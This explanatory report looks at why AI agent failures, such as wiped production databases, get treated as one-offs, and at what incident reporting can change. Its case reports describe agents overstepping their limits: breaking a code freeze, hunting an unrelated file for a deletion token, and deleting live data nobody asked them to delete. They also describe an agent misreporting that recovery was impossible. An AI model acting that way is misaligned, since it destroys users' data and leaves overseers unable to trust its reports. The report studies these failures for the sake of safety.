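# Why single AI failures such as wiped databases are treated as one-offs, and what incident reporting can change

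## What counts as an AI incident, a near miss and a one-off

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps cause harm. In one kind that has recurred since 2025, an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools instead of only producing text, deletes a company's working data. Suppose the owner of a small online bookshop asks a coding agent to tidy up a test database, and the agent wipes the database that holds customers' orders. The bookshop had left an administrator's password in a file and had no recent backup, so the loss is easy to explain. But other firms run the same agent, and some of them also keep passwords in files. Anyone who hears of the event has to decide whether it shows a problem with that bookshop or with AI agents more generally. The answer determines whether the owner has to change some habits or the agent's maker has to change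 the product.

### How an agent comes to delete live data

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that gives it tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding". A coding agent's most important tool is the command line, the text window through which programmers operate a computer. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for dozens of rounds.

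*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, says that older AI failures may come down to one input and one output, but agent failures unfold over a series of reasoning steps and tool calls. An account of the bookshop incident that gives only the last command would leave out where the agent found the password and which database it was supposed to clean.

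Whether a delete command succeeds depends partly on the agent's own software. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code has a manual mode, in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files or run commands. It also has an auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in current versions, in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead. By default, this second model blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live services and commands that tear down whole pieces of infrastructure. Users can switch off most of these checks, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

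If the command gets through, the database checks the credential sent with it (a password or an access token) and that credential's permissions. It can't detect whether a person or an agent sent the command. An agent with an administrator's credential therefore has an administrator's power, and agents commonly start out this way. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who make a database tool themselves, tested agents built on small AI models against nine database systems. They gave each agent the identity provided in the vendor's quick-start instructions. For most of the systems, that identity was a superuser, an account with no restrictions. Some systems required no login.

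Companies usually keep their data in more than one place. The production database holds the live data that the service depends on. Staging is a rehearsal copy, where mistakes should do no harm. A backup is a copy kept for restoring lost data. This arrangement protects a company only if the agent can tell production from staging and cannot reach the backup. Both conditions failed in experiments by Kaya and colleagues. On Valkey, a system that divides its data into numbered databases, the researchers had put production in number 0, where every new connection begins. In 23 of the 57 Valkey runs that lost data, the agent sent a wipe command meant for staging and emptied production. Across all nine systems with default settings, 392 runs ended in permanent loss. In 215 of those, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table stored beside the original.

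### Harm, near harm and hazard

When a backup is lost but the original is intact, it is hard to say whether an incident has occurred, because nobody has been harmed yet. The two best-known definitions treat such cases differently.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that records incidents in a common form so that people can compare them. Contributors and editors fill it mostly from news reports. It counts any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors can test whether a system is implicated by asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

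The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, so a wiped database can qualify. They call an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm a hazard, and include near misses in that category.

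In ordinary use, a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Atherton and McGregor are more precise. For the AI Incident Database, something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that counts as near harm. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own odd movement and shuts down, because the safeguard that prevented the harm was built into the system.

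Four hypothetical bookshops use the same agent, and in each one it issues the same mistaken command to delete the production database. The classifications below illustrate how much the choice of definition matters. They are one reading of the two definitions, and an editor might dispute some of them.

| What happened next | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The orders are gone and the last backup is a month old | Incident | Incident |
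| An employee sees the command and cuts the connection in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The orders vanish, and the owner restores them within the hour from a copy at another provider | Probably an incident (near harm) | Hazard, or an incident if the lost hour cost sales |
| The agent's own safety check blocks the command | Usually not an incident | Possibly a hazard |

The four identical mistakes count as about three incidents under one definition and one or two under the other. Measuring how often the agent makes this mistake requires all four cases, including the blocked command, which would almost never appear in an archive built on news reports. The bookshop that restored its orders is also a realistic case. Kaya and colleagues begin with three real deletions from 2025 and 2026, and in all three the company got its data back.

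The line between harm and near harm is also hard to draw after the fact. Of 100 early records labelled on this point, the AI Incident Database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Terms from other fields do not carry over either. According to the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, an accident in aviation involves serious damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raised the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns someone. The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) says its founders decided against "accident" and "failure" because those words leave out deliberate harm, and against "hazard" because it does not name an event.

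Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and chose to count near misses as incidents. Lawmakers have mostly defined narrower categories of serious incident that must be reported. Researchers who study agents also distinguish actual harm from demonstrated weaknesses. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events, of which only 184 involved a real consequence for a real party. Most of the others were security findings and research demonstrations.

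The archive with the broader definition is the smaller one. In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's monitor sorts news stories automatically and may file one event as several when articles about it appear more than four days apart. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit and check reports. At least for now, an archive's size seems to depend more on how it gathers material than on how it defines an incident.

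### One-offs and shared causes

A one-off is a failure that somebody judges to have come from circumstances unlikely to recur elsewhere. A systemic cause is one that many deployments share, such as a tendency of the model, a product's default permissions or a common industry practice. Calling a deletion a one-off is therefore a prediction, and it can be wrong even if every stated fact is right. The bookshop did leave a password in a file, but calling its deletion a one-off is right only if few other deployments would have failed the same way.

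Most agent failures have causes of both kinds. Kumar and colleagues describe them as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. In database experiments using default settings, Kaya and colleagues found no permanent loss in 432 runs on Apache Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. On SQLite, 15% of runs ended in permanent loss, counting backup copies as well as originals. Across the AI models, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. The experiments used small models in an artificial shop, so these percentages don't show how often commercial agents destroy data. But they do show how two competent investigators could examine the same deletion and one could blame the database while the other blamed the model. It can also be hard to tell whether a cause is local. A password that grants unlimited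 access may look like one owner's carelessness even when the vendor's instructions give every customer the same access.

The AI Incident Database has no label for a one-off, but it labels some repeats as "variants". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the term in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* for a new event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. They expected text-generating models to produce many failures of the same type. If a rival company's agent wiped a database using a similar stray password, the event would not be a variant, because the system is different. Editors could at most link the two records as related. A cause found throughout the industry can therefore appear in the database as many separate incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists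 whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect count of repeats would leave out how often the failure could have happened and did not. Mengesha and colleagues call this exposure, "the opportunity for harm to occur". They point out that a raw count mixes exposure with two other things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

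For deleted databases, a sensible unit of exposure would be one working session in which an agent holds a credential that can delete live data. Suppose an archive records 12 deletions one year and 40 the next, and people report deletions as readily as before. If the number of sessions grew tenfold, the rate per session fell by two thirds. If the number of sessions stayed flat, the rate more than tripled, so the agents or their set-ups got worse. Readers can't tell from the counts alone which happened. Usage figures are not public for most kinds of AI harm, so researchers use proxies for exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses such proxies as denominators to turn counts into rates. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure.

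### Whether people dismiss failures, and whether they are wrong to

The complaint that institutions treat AI failures as one-offs makes two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that users, companies, journalists and regulators attribute these failures to local causes and move on. The normative claim is that they are wrong to do so, given what they could have known. Either can be true without the other. For example, a company may blame a customer for self-serving reasons and still be right that the customer's set-up was unusual. Many people may also do the opposite and conclude far too much about AI from one bad event, in which case the descriptive claim would be false.

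Company statements, users' posts and press coverage record how people publicly explained particular deletions, but they are a poor guide to what anyone privately believed. Controlled experiments are a better guide, because researchers can show everyone the same failure, change one detail and measure what people conclude. However, the participants usually have nothing of their own at stake.

The normative claim is harder to support. Given an assumption about exposure, statistics can limit how far one event should shift an estimate. Case reports add mechanisms, and a mechanism that appears at several unrelated companies is hard to call local. A postmortem, the written account of how and why a failure happened and what will change, can trace the mechanism behind a single event further back than a news story does. Registries and surveys cover many more events in much less depth, mostly without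 exposure figures. Aviation and medicine have long records of failures that looked isolated until people pooled their reports. Historians tend to pick those cases because they ended that way, so the cases prove that people can mistake a pattern for isolated failures but give little evidence of how often they do. There are also a few episodes in AI in which an institution changed its view after somebody counted cases. Reporting law affects all of this evidence because it determines which failures people have to record.

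## Case reports: databases and files deleted by AI agents, 2025–2026

Most of what the public knows about agents deleting data comes from the people who lost it, often in posts they wrote within days. Two cases have firmer support because the company that supplied the technology also gave an account. One happened on the coding platform Replit in July 2025, and the other at PocketOS, a small software firm, in April 2026. In both cases, the user at first had good reason to think the data was permanently lost, but it was recovered.

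### Replit, July 2025

An AI agent supplied by the app host Replit deleted an app's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building the app with the agent by describing what he wanted in ordinary language, which programmers call vibe coding. He had declared the freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. According to SaaStr's own account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

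Those warnings were the only safeguard. SaaStr writes that users could not enforce a freeze on Replit. Replit apps also used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent therefore already had access to the live data, without having to find a password or mistake the live database for a test one.

It is harder to say why the agent sent the command. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing (Fortune, 2025). But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text, and may not match the actual cause. This agent was wrong even about something much easier to check, telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a Replit project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data.

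Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that he ran the rollback and it worked. Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", which probably means without the agent. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr attributes the agent's false answer to its lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If so, the agent could have got this wrong without anything like an intention to deceive. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but that claim comes only from Lemkin's side.

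Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". He added that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, according to Dhaka Stream. Replit began to give apps separate development and production databases, and Masad promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit's current *Data recovery* documentation describes a separate recovery method for each database.

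### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that some car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened on Friday 24 April. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch (a login detail was not the one the system expected). The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

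The agent needed an access token to do that. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. (Some retellings name an Amazon Web Services key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token.) The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. Railway did not require confirmation. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

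Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The rule as quoted covers commands to Git, the program that keeps a project's past versions, so the request to Railway did not literally break it. That does little to excuse the agent, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it also quoted an instruction never to guess.

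Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's about the request, the token and the immediate deletion, but not about how Railway's tokens work. Crane wrote that every token has full powers. Abdelwahab writes that some tokens are limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest access possible. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

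Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The later recovery shows that the data survived somewhere, though Crane had no way to see that. Abdelwahab also acknowledges a gap in Railway's safeguards. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

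A little over 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. Many accounts misread that figure as the length of the outage, which neither he nor Railway gives. By then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup. The disruption was still serious. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has everything back.

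Records of both incidents still repeat early accounts that were later corrected. In the OECD's automated monitor, the AI-written entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. The one on Replit, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, gives "permanent data loss" as part of the reason for classing the event as an incident. Writing a week after the PocketOS recovery, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that PocketOS had to use the old backup, then quoted a Railway employee saying that the company had restored the data. A count of permanent losses based on records like these would include at least two that did not happen.

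### Later cases

On 26 February 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in March in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He had asked Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a stored record of what exists. A mix-up over that record produced duplicate resources. When the agent ran a command to remove the duplicates, it also removed the live course platform.

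The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a personal project. Its developer had asked an agent running Claude Opus 5 to repair the structure of a database. On 28 July the agent ran a comparison with Prisma, a tool for managing such changes. Prisma can use a "shadow" database for this, a disposable database that it can empty. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. A person reading the command might well have approved it, because it appears to compare two versions of a database.

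In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian retelling, gives more detail. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs went without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows folders, each really a link to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written the faulty cleanup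 script itself.

The most widely shared story of the autumn was probably not an AI failure. On 14 October, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, repeated a claim by unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto a server, where it deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed a person and a failed backup, but Landymore thought its wording left room for some AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survives, and the recut season will air in 2027. TV4 commissioned the series, so its finding is not independent, but nobody has gone on record with evidence against it.

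The table compares the six cases. "Apparent assumption" means what would have to be true for the agent's command to make sense.

| Case | Task given | Access held | Instruction broken? | Apparent assumption | Recovery | Who told the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app (changes frozen at the time) | Direct access to the app's only database | Yes, the code freeze | Unclear; the agent later mentioned empty query results | Yes, by rollback | The user; Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
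| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Yes, according to the user | The volume belonged to staging only | Yes, about three days later | The user and the hosting company |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Move another website; remove duplicates | Power to create and destroy live systems | No; the user let the command run | Only duplicates would go | Yes, after about 24 hours | The user only |
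| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Repair a database's structure | Live database, with the user's permission | None reported | The live database was the disposable one | Mostly recovered or rebuilt | The user only, on Reddit |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Rebuild a test copy of a project | The user's own files | Yes, to leave the originals alone | Linked folders were part of the copy | Unclear; the Git history needed for recovery was lost too | The user only, in a deleted Reddit post |
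| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Unknown | A server, according to unnamed sources | Unknown | Unknown | Raw footage survived; the show needs a recut | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster denies that AI was involved |

### What recurs and what differs

In all five cases other than the Swedish one, the separation between a disposable copy and the real thing was missing or failed. On Replit, one database served as both. The PocketOS agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, and the Opus 5 agent used a live address where a disposable one belonged. Grigorev's agent worked from a record that included the live platform, and in the September case, links in the test copy led to the working files. A tired programmer could make any of these mistakes, and the small models that Kaya and colleagues tested repeatedly made a similar one.

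All five agents also had enough access to destroy something valuable. Replit's agent had it by design, while Grigorev and the Reddit user with the Opus 5 agent knowingly granted it. The September agent had the ordinary permissions of any program running on its user's computer. Only the PocketOS agent searched for a credential it had not been given for its job. Narrower permissions would have helped in most of these cases, but carefully limiting the agent's own login might not have prevented Crane's loss, because the token was in another file.

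A missing confirmation step is also common in these cases, but the DataTalks.Club case suggests that people expect too much of confirmation. The agent said it would use Terraform's destroy command and explained why. Grigorev read the explanation, found it logical and did not stop the agent, because both had misunderstood the consequences in the same way. Asking a person for approval helps only if the request makes clear what will be deleted, and the Opus 5 agent's command would not have made that clear either.

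These agents more often acted on an assumption they had not checked than disobeyed an order. The evidence for such an assumption is strongest where it is visible in the command itself, as with the live address in the Opus 5 case, and weakest on Replit, where it comes only from what the agent wrote afterwards. On Replit and in the September case, the agent did break an explicit order from the user, and Crane makes a fair argument that his agent did the same. Grigorev's agent had no such order. It had advised him to keep the two websites' systems apart, and he overruled it to save a few dollars a month.

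The agents' behavior after the deletions also varied. Replit's agent misstated the chances of recovery. The agent in the September case told its user to stop and read because it had broken something.

In the Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev cases, the company that ran the storage still had a usable copy of the data, a pattern that the early reports missed. Lemkin's agent had told him that no copy existed, the backups had looked unavailable on Crane's screen, and Grigorev could not open the snapshot he was looking for until AWS restored it. When files are on a developer's own computer, no storage company holds a second copy, and several agents have deleted such files. In December 2025 Claude Code ran a deletion command with a stray reference to the user's home directory, the folder that holds nearly everything a person keeps on a computer. Willison (2025) reproduced the command, and Docker, a software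 vendor, lists documents, family photos and stored passwords among the losses. Tom's Hardware published two more such reports in August 2026. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer was testing protections against such deletions.

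### How far the stories can be trusted

Replit and PocketOS are the best-supported cases because a second party with different interests confirmed the deletion. Grigorev's account has no outside confirmation, but he blames himself in it and gives times, commands and row counts, so there is little reason to doubt the outline. The two Reddit stories are weaker because each rests on one witness. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Opus 5 case, but two appear to retell the first. InternetUA likewise relied on TechRadar's coverage, which relied on the Reddit post. The Swedish story shows the risk of relying on one source. It changed within a week because a broadcaster had reason to investigate and deny it, but people rarely have such a reason to check an anonymous developer's post.

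Even without the doubtful cases, there is enough evidence to establish that agents delete live data nobody asked them to delete. Replit's agent, Cursor and Claude Code have all done it, on storage run by different companies. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's own forum, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, reported losing a whole project folder and received an apology. It is therefore hard to attribute every case to a defect in one product, but the cause could still lie in the model. According to their users, all the agents described here except Replit's ran a Claude model. Claude models may be unusually prone to this mistake, or many people may simply choose them when they let an agent run commands.

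Distinguishing between those explanations, or estimating how often agents delete data, requires exposure figures, and these stories contain almost none. Some deletions also never become public. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all had an audience and were willing to share an embarrassing loss, but a larger company might have said nothing. The September developer, unusually, mentioned the jobs that went well, ten out of eleven. His figures still can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because he wrote the post only after the eleventh job went wrong.

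## How companies, users and the press explained the failures

Companies whose agents or servers were involved in these failures seldom denied that something had gone wrong, but they argued about the cause. Amazon is the best-documented example because it published two statements and reporters saw internal papers meant for its engineers.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro ran into a problem while working on its own at AWS, the company's cloud division. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* attributes this account to Amazon employees who spoke anonymously to the *Financial Times*. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* quotes one of them, a senior AWS employee, who counted at least two recent outages in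 which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without stepping in. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon told the FT, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error," according to Futurism, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The FT's story then spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a widely read technology news aggregator, and AWS responded with a public rebuttal that GeekWire called "unusually pointed."

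Amazon mostly blames permissions. It says the engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to a login, was misconfigured and gave "broader permissions than expected" (quoted in The Decoder). Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and Amazon argues that any other developer tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have done the same damage with the same role. Its rebuttal adds that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted Amazon about the disruption. Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production, and it says it reviews every such incident internally, whatever the effect on customers. It also told the FT that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

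The limited scope is easy to believe, since the FT's own source called the outages small. The number of outages is less clear. Amazon told the FT about "both instances" and said the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, but in its rebuttal it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can both be true if the second failure happened in an internal system outside AWS, but the rebuttal does not describe that failure.

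Amazon made a statistical claim when it called AI's involvement a "coincidence", and the claim is partly reasonable. If agents made half of a company's changes and caused failures at the same rate as people, they would still be involved in about half of its outages, so a couple of outages involving AI prove little. But to show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need to compare failures per change with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty, and its rebuttal gives neither rate. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a comparison by the code-review company CodeRabbit, which examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found roughly 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. This is only weak evidence against Amazon's claim, because CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result and flawed code is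 a different problem from an agent that deletes a running system.

A bigger gap in Amazon's account is that the misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment, but a competent one might not have, and the FT's sources evidently thought the agent's decision was important. The AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), also calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events". Since the monitor works from news stories, the entry is probably repeating the FT's account rather than independently confirming it.

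### The reference that disappeared

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one six-hour incident, shoppers could not check out or see prices. Amazon held a meeting about the incidents on 10 March, preceded by a briefing document (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the document described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully worked out safeguards.

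The FT saw two versions of the document, and the later one no longer included the reference to AI-assisted changes. The broadcaster CNBC, which also saw internal papers, reported the deletion too. Those papers included a note to staff from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure. He too acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

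Amazon published a second rebuttal, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon called the outages "separate, unrelated operational issues". It also denied the Ars Technica headline's claim that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and pointed out that the FT had since corrected some of its initial assertions.

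The rebuttal and the first draft may both be accurate, because they cover different periods. Amazon counted one AI-related outage out of four in a single week in March, while the pattern in the draft, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of the previous year.

The version prepared for the meeting no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes as a possible common factor in the incidents. Outsiders do not know who removed the reference or why. A manager may have checked the claim and found it unsupported, in which case the deletion was ordinary editing. Someone may also have worried about a leak.

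Amazon's two rebuttals describe similar failures. In December, a user's mistake did damage because a role had too many permissions. In March, Amazon said its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Twice in about three months, an engineer working with an AI tool made a mistake that Amazon's controls failed to contain. The problem may be with Amazon's controls and not with AI, but it is hard to call the two accidents unrelated.

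### Replit, Railway and the case against the user

Replit's chief executive did not blame Jason Lemkin for the deletion. Railway held Jer Crane partly responsible because his token had wide access, but it also admitted gaps in its own product. Replit later separated development databases from production ones, and Railway began delaying deletions sent through its API.

Both companies changed the product for every customer after one customer's loss, so they did not dismiss it as a one-off. But both deletions were widely publicized, and quieter ones may not have led to the same changes. Each company also fixed only its own product. Railway could delay deletions, but only Cursor and Anthropic could investigate why an agent made from Cursor's editor and Anthropic's model had looked for a token in an unrelated file.

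There is a reasonable case for blaming users, and one of them has made it himself. Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev, after an AI agent deleted his course platform, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Users also know things the vendor cannot, such as which data is irreplaceable and when somebody last tested the backup. If users had been more careful, several of the losses would have been smaller or would not have happened.

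But carelessness can also be a shared cause. Some programmers let an agent act without asking because it saves time, which is much of the reason to use an agent. Nolan reports that companies have been pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight, and quotes an Amazon engineer who says people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If thousands of users have the same reason to drop the same check, telling each of them to be careful after a loss is unlikely to help much. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for Lemkin's loss, since he tried to be careful but had no way to enforce his code freeze.

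### How a true explanation can leave out a shared cause

A deletion usually happens only when several conditions hold at once, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. An investigator can therefore correctly name one condition as a cause and still omit another that matters more to everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 bookshops use the same agent, which occasionally tries to delete data it has not checked. In 950 shops, the agent's login cannot delete live data, so the attempt produces an error message that nobody reads. In the other 50 it can, and over a year ten of those shops lose their order records. All ten investigate and correctly conclude that the login had too many permissions, since narrower ones would have saved the data. They fix their logins, but the other 40 shops remain exposed. No report mentions that the agent tries to delete unchecked data, which it still does in all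 1,000 shops.

People explain a failure differently depending on what they compare. Comparing a company that lost its data with one that didn't draws attention to permissions, while comparing the agent with a careful employee who has the same login draws attention to how the agent tends to act. Amazon made the first kind of comparison when it said that any tool could have caused the Kiro outage. The employees who called the outage foreseeable seem to have been making the second.

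The psychologist James Reason described a related choice in his 2000 *British Medical Journal* article, *Human error: models and management*. The person approach, as he called it, traces an accident to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of whoever made the last mistake. The system approach treats mistakes as expected and examines why the defences did not stop them. Reason thought managers had an interest in the person approach because it separates an individual's act from the institution's responsibility. But it also hides recurring patterns, since the same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistake in different people.

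Amazon's response to the Kiro outage mixes the person and system approaches. Blaming "user error" fits the person approach, but mandatory peer review is a system remedy that would make little sense if one engineer had been the only problem. A role with excessive permissions is also a good example of what Reason called a latent condition, a weakness that goes unnoticed until someone's action exposes it. On Reason's view, Amazon could be right that AI was not the main cause and still be wrong to place most of the blame on the user.

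In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, examined who gets blamed when a person and a machine share control. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them by showing that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

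Amazon's account of the wiki incident follows the same pattern. An old page contained bad information, an AI tool based its advice on that page, an engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the damage spread. The label given to the incident refers only to the engineer's part. Whether that was unfair depends on how much control the engineer had. An engineer who could easily have checked the wiki page was in a better position than the operators at Three Mile Island, but Amazon's statement doesn't include enough detail to tell whether that was the case.

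### Why other people do not see themselves in the story

Even a full and fair account of a failure may not change what other firms do. The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods called one reason "distancing through differencing". People who review an accident elsewhere look for ways the place, staff and equipment differ from their own, and conclude that it could not happen to them. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire at a high-technology factory that was well run by almost any standard. Safety systems put the fire out automatically, but managers, safety officers and workers still took a narrow view of the warning.

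Blaming the user makes this kind of distancing easy. A developer who reads about PocketOS can notice that Crane kept a token with unrestricted permissions in a file, did not know what the token could do and had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Those details are accurate, and the developer's own firm may well differ on all of them, but the differences would not necessarily have stopped the agent. A firm with fresher backups would have lost less, but its agent might still have searched for a token and found one. Some differences do matter, so a firm that decides a story doesn't apply to it is sometimes right.

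News coverage could push readers in the same direction. In experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed different groups of people different versions of a television news report. Episodic versions followed a particular person, such as somebody living in poverty, while thematic versions presented poverty as a national trend. When asked who was responsible for poverty, viewers of episodic reports were more likely to hold poor people responsible, and viewers of thematic reports were more likely to point to society or the government. The effect varied by subject and was weak for unemployment.

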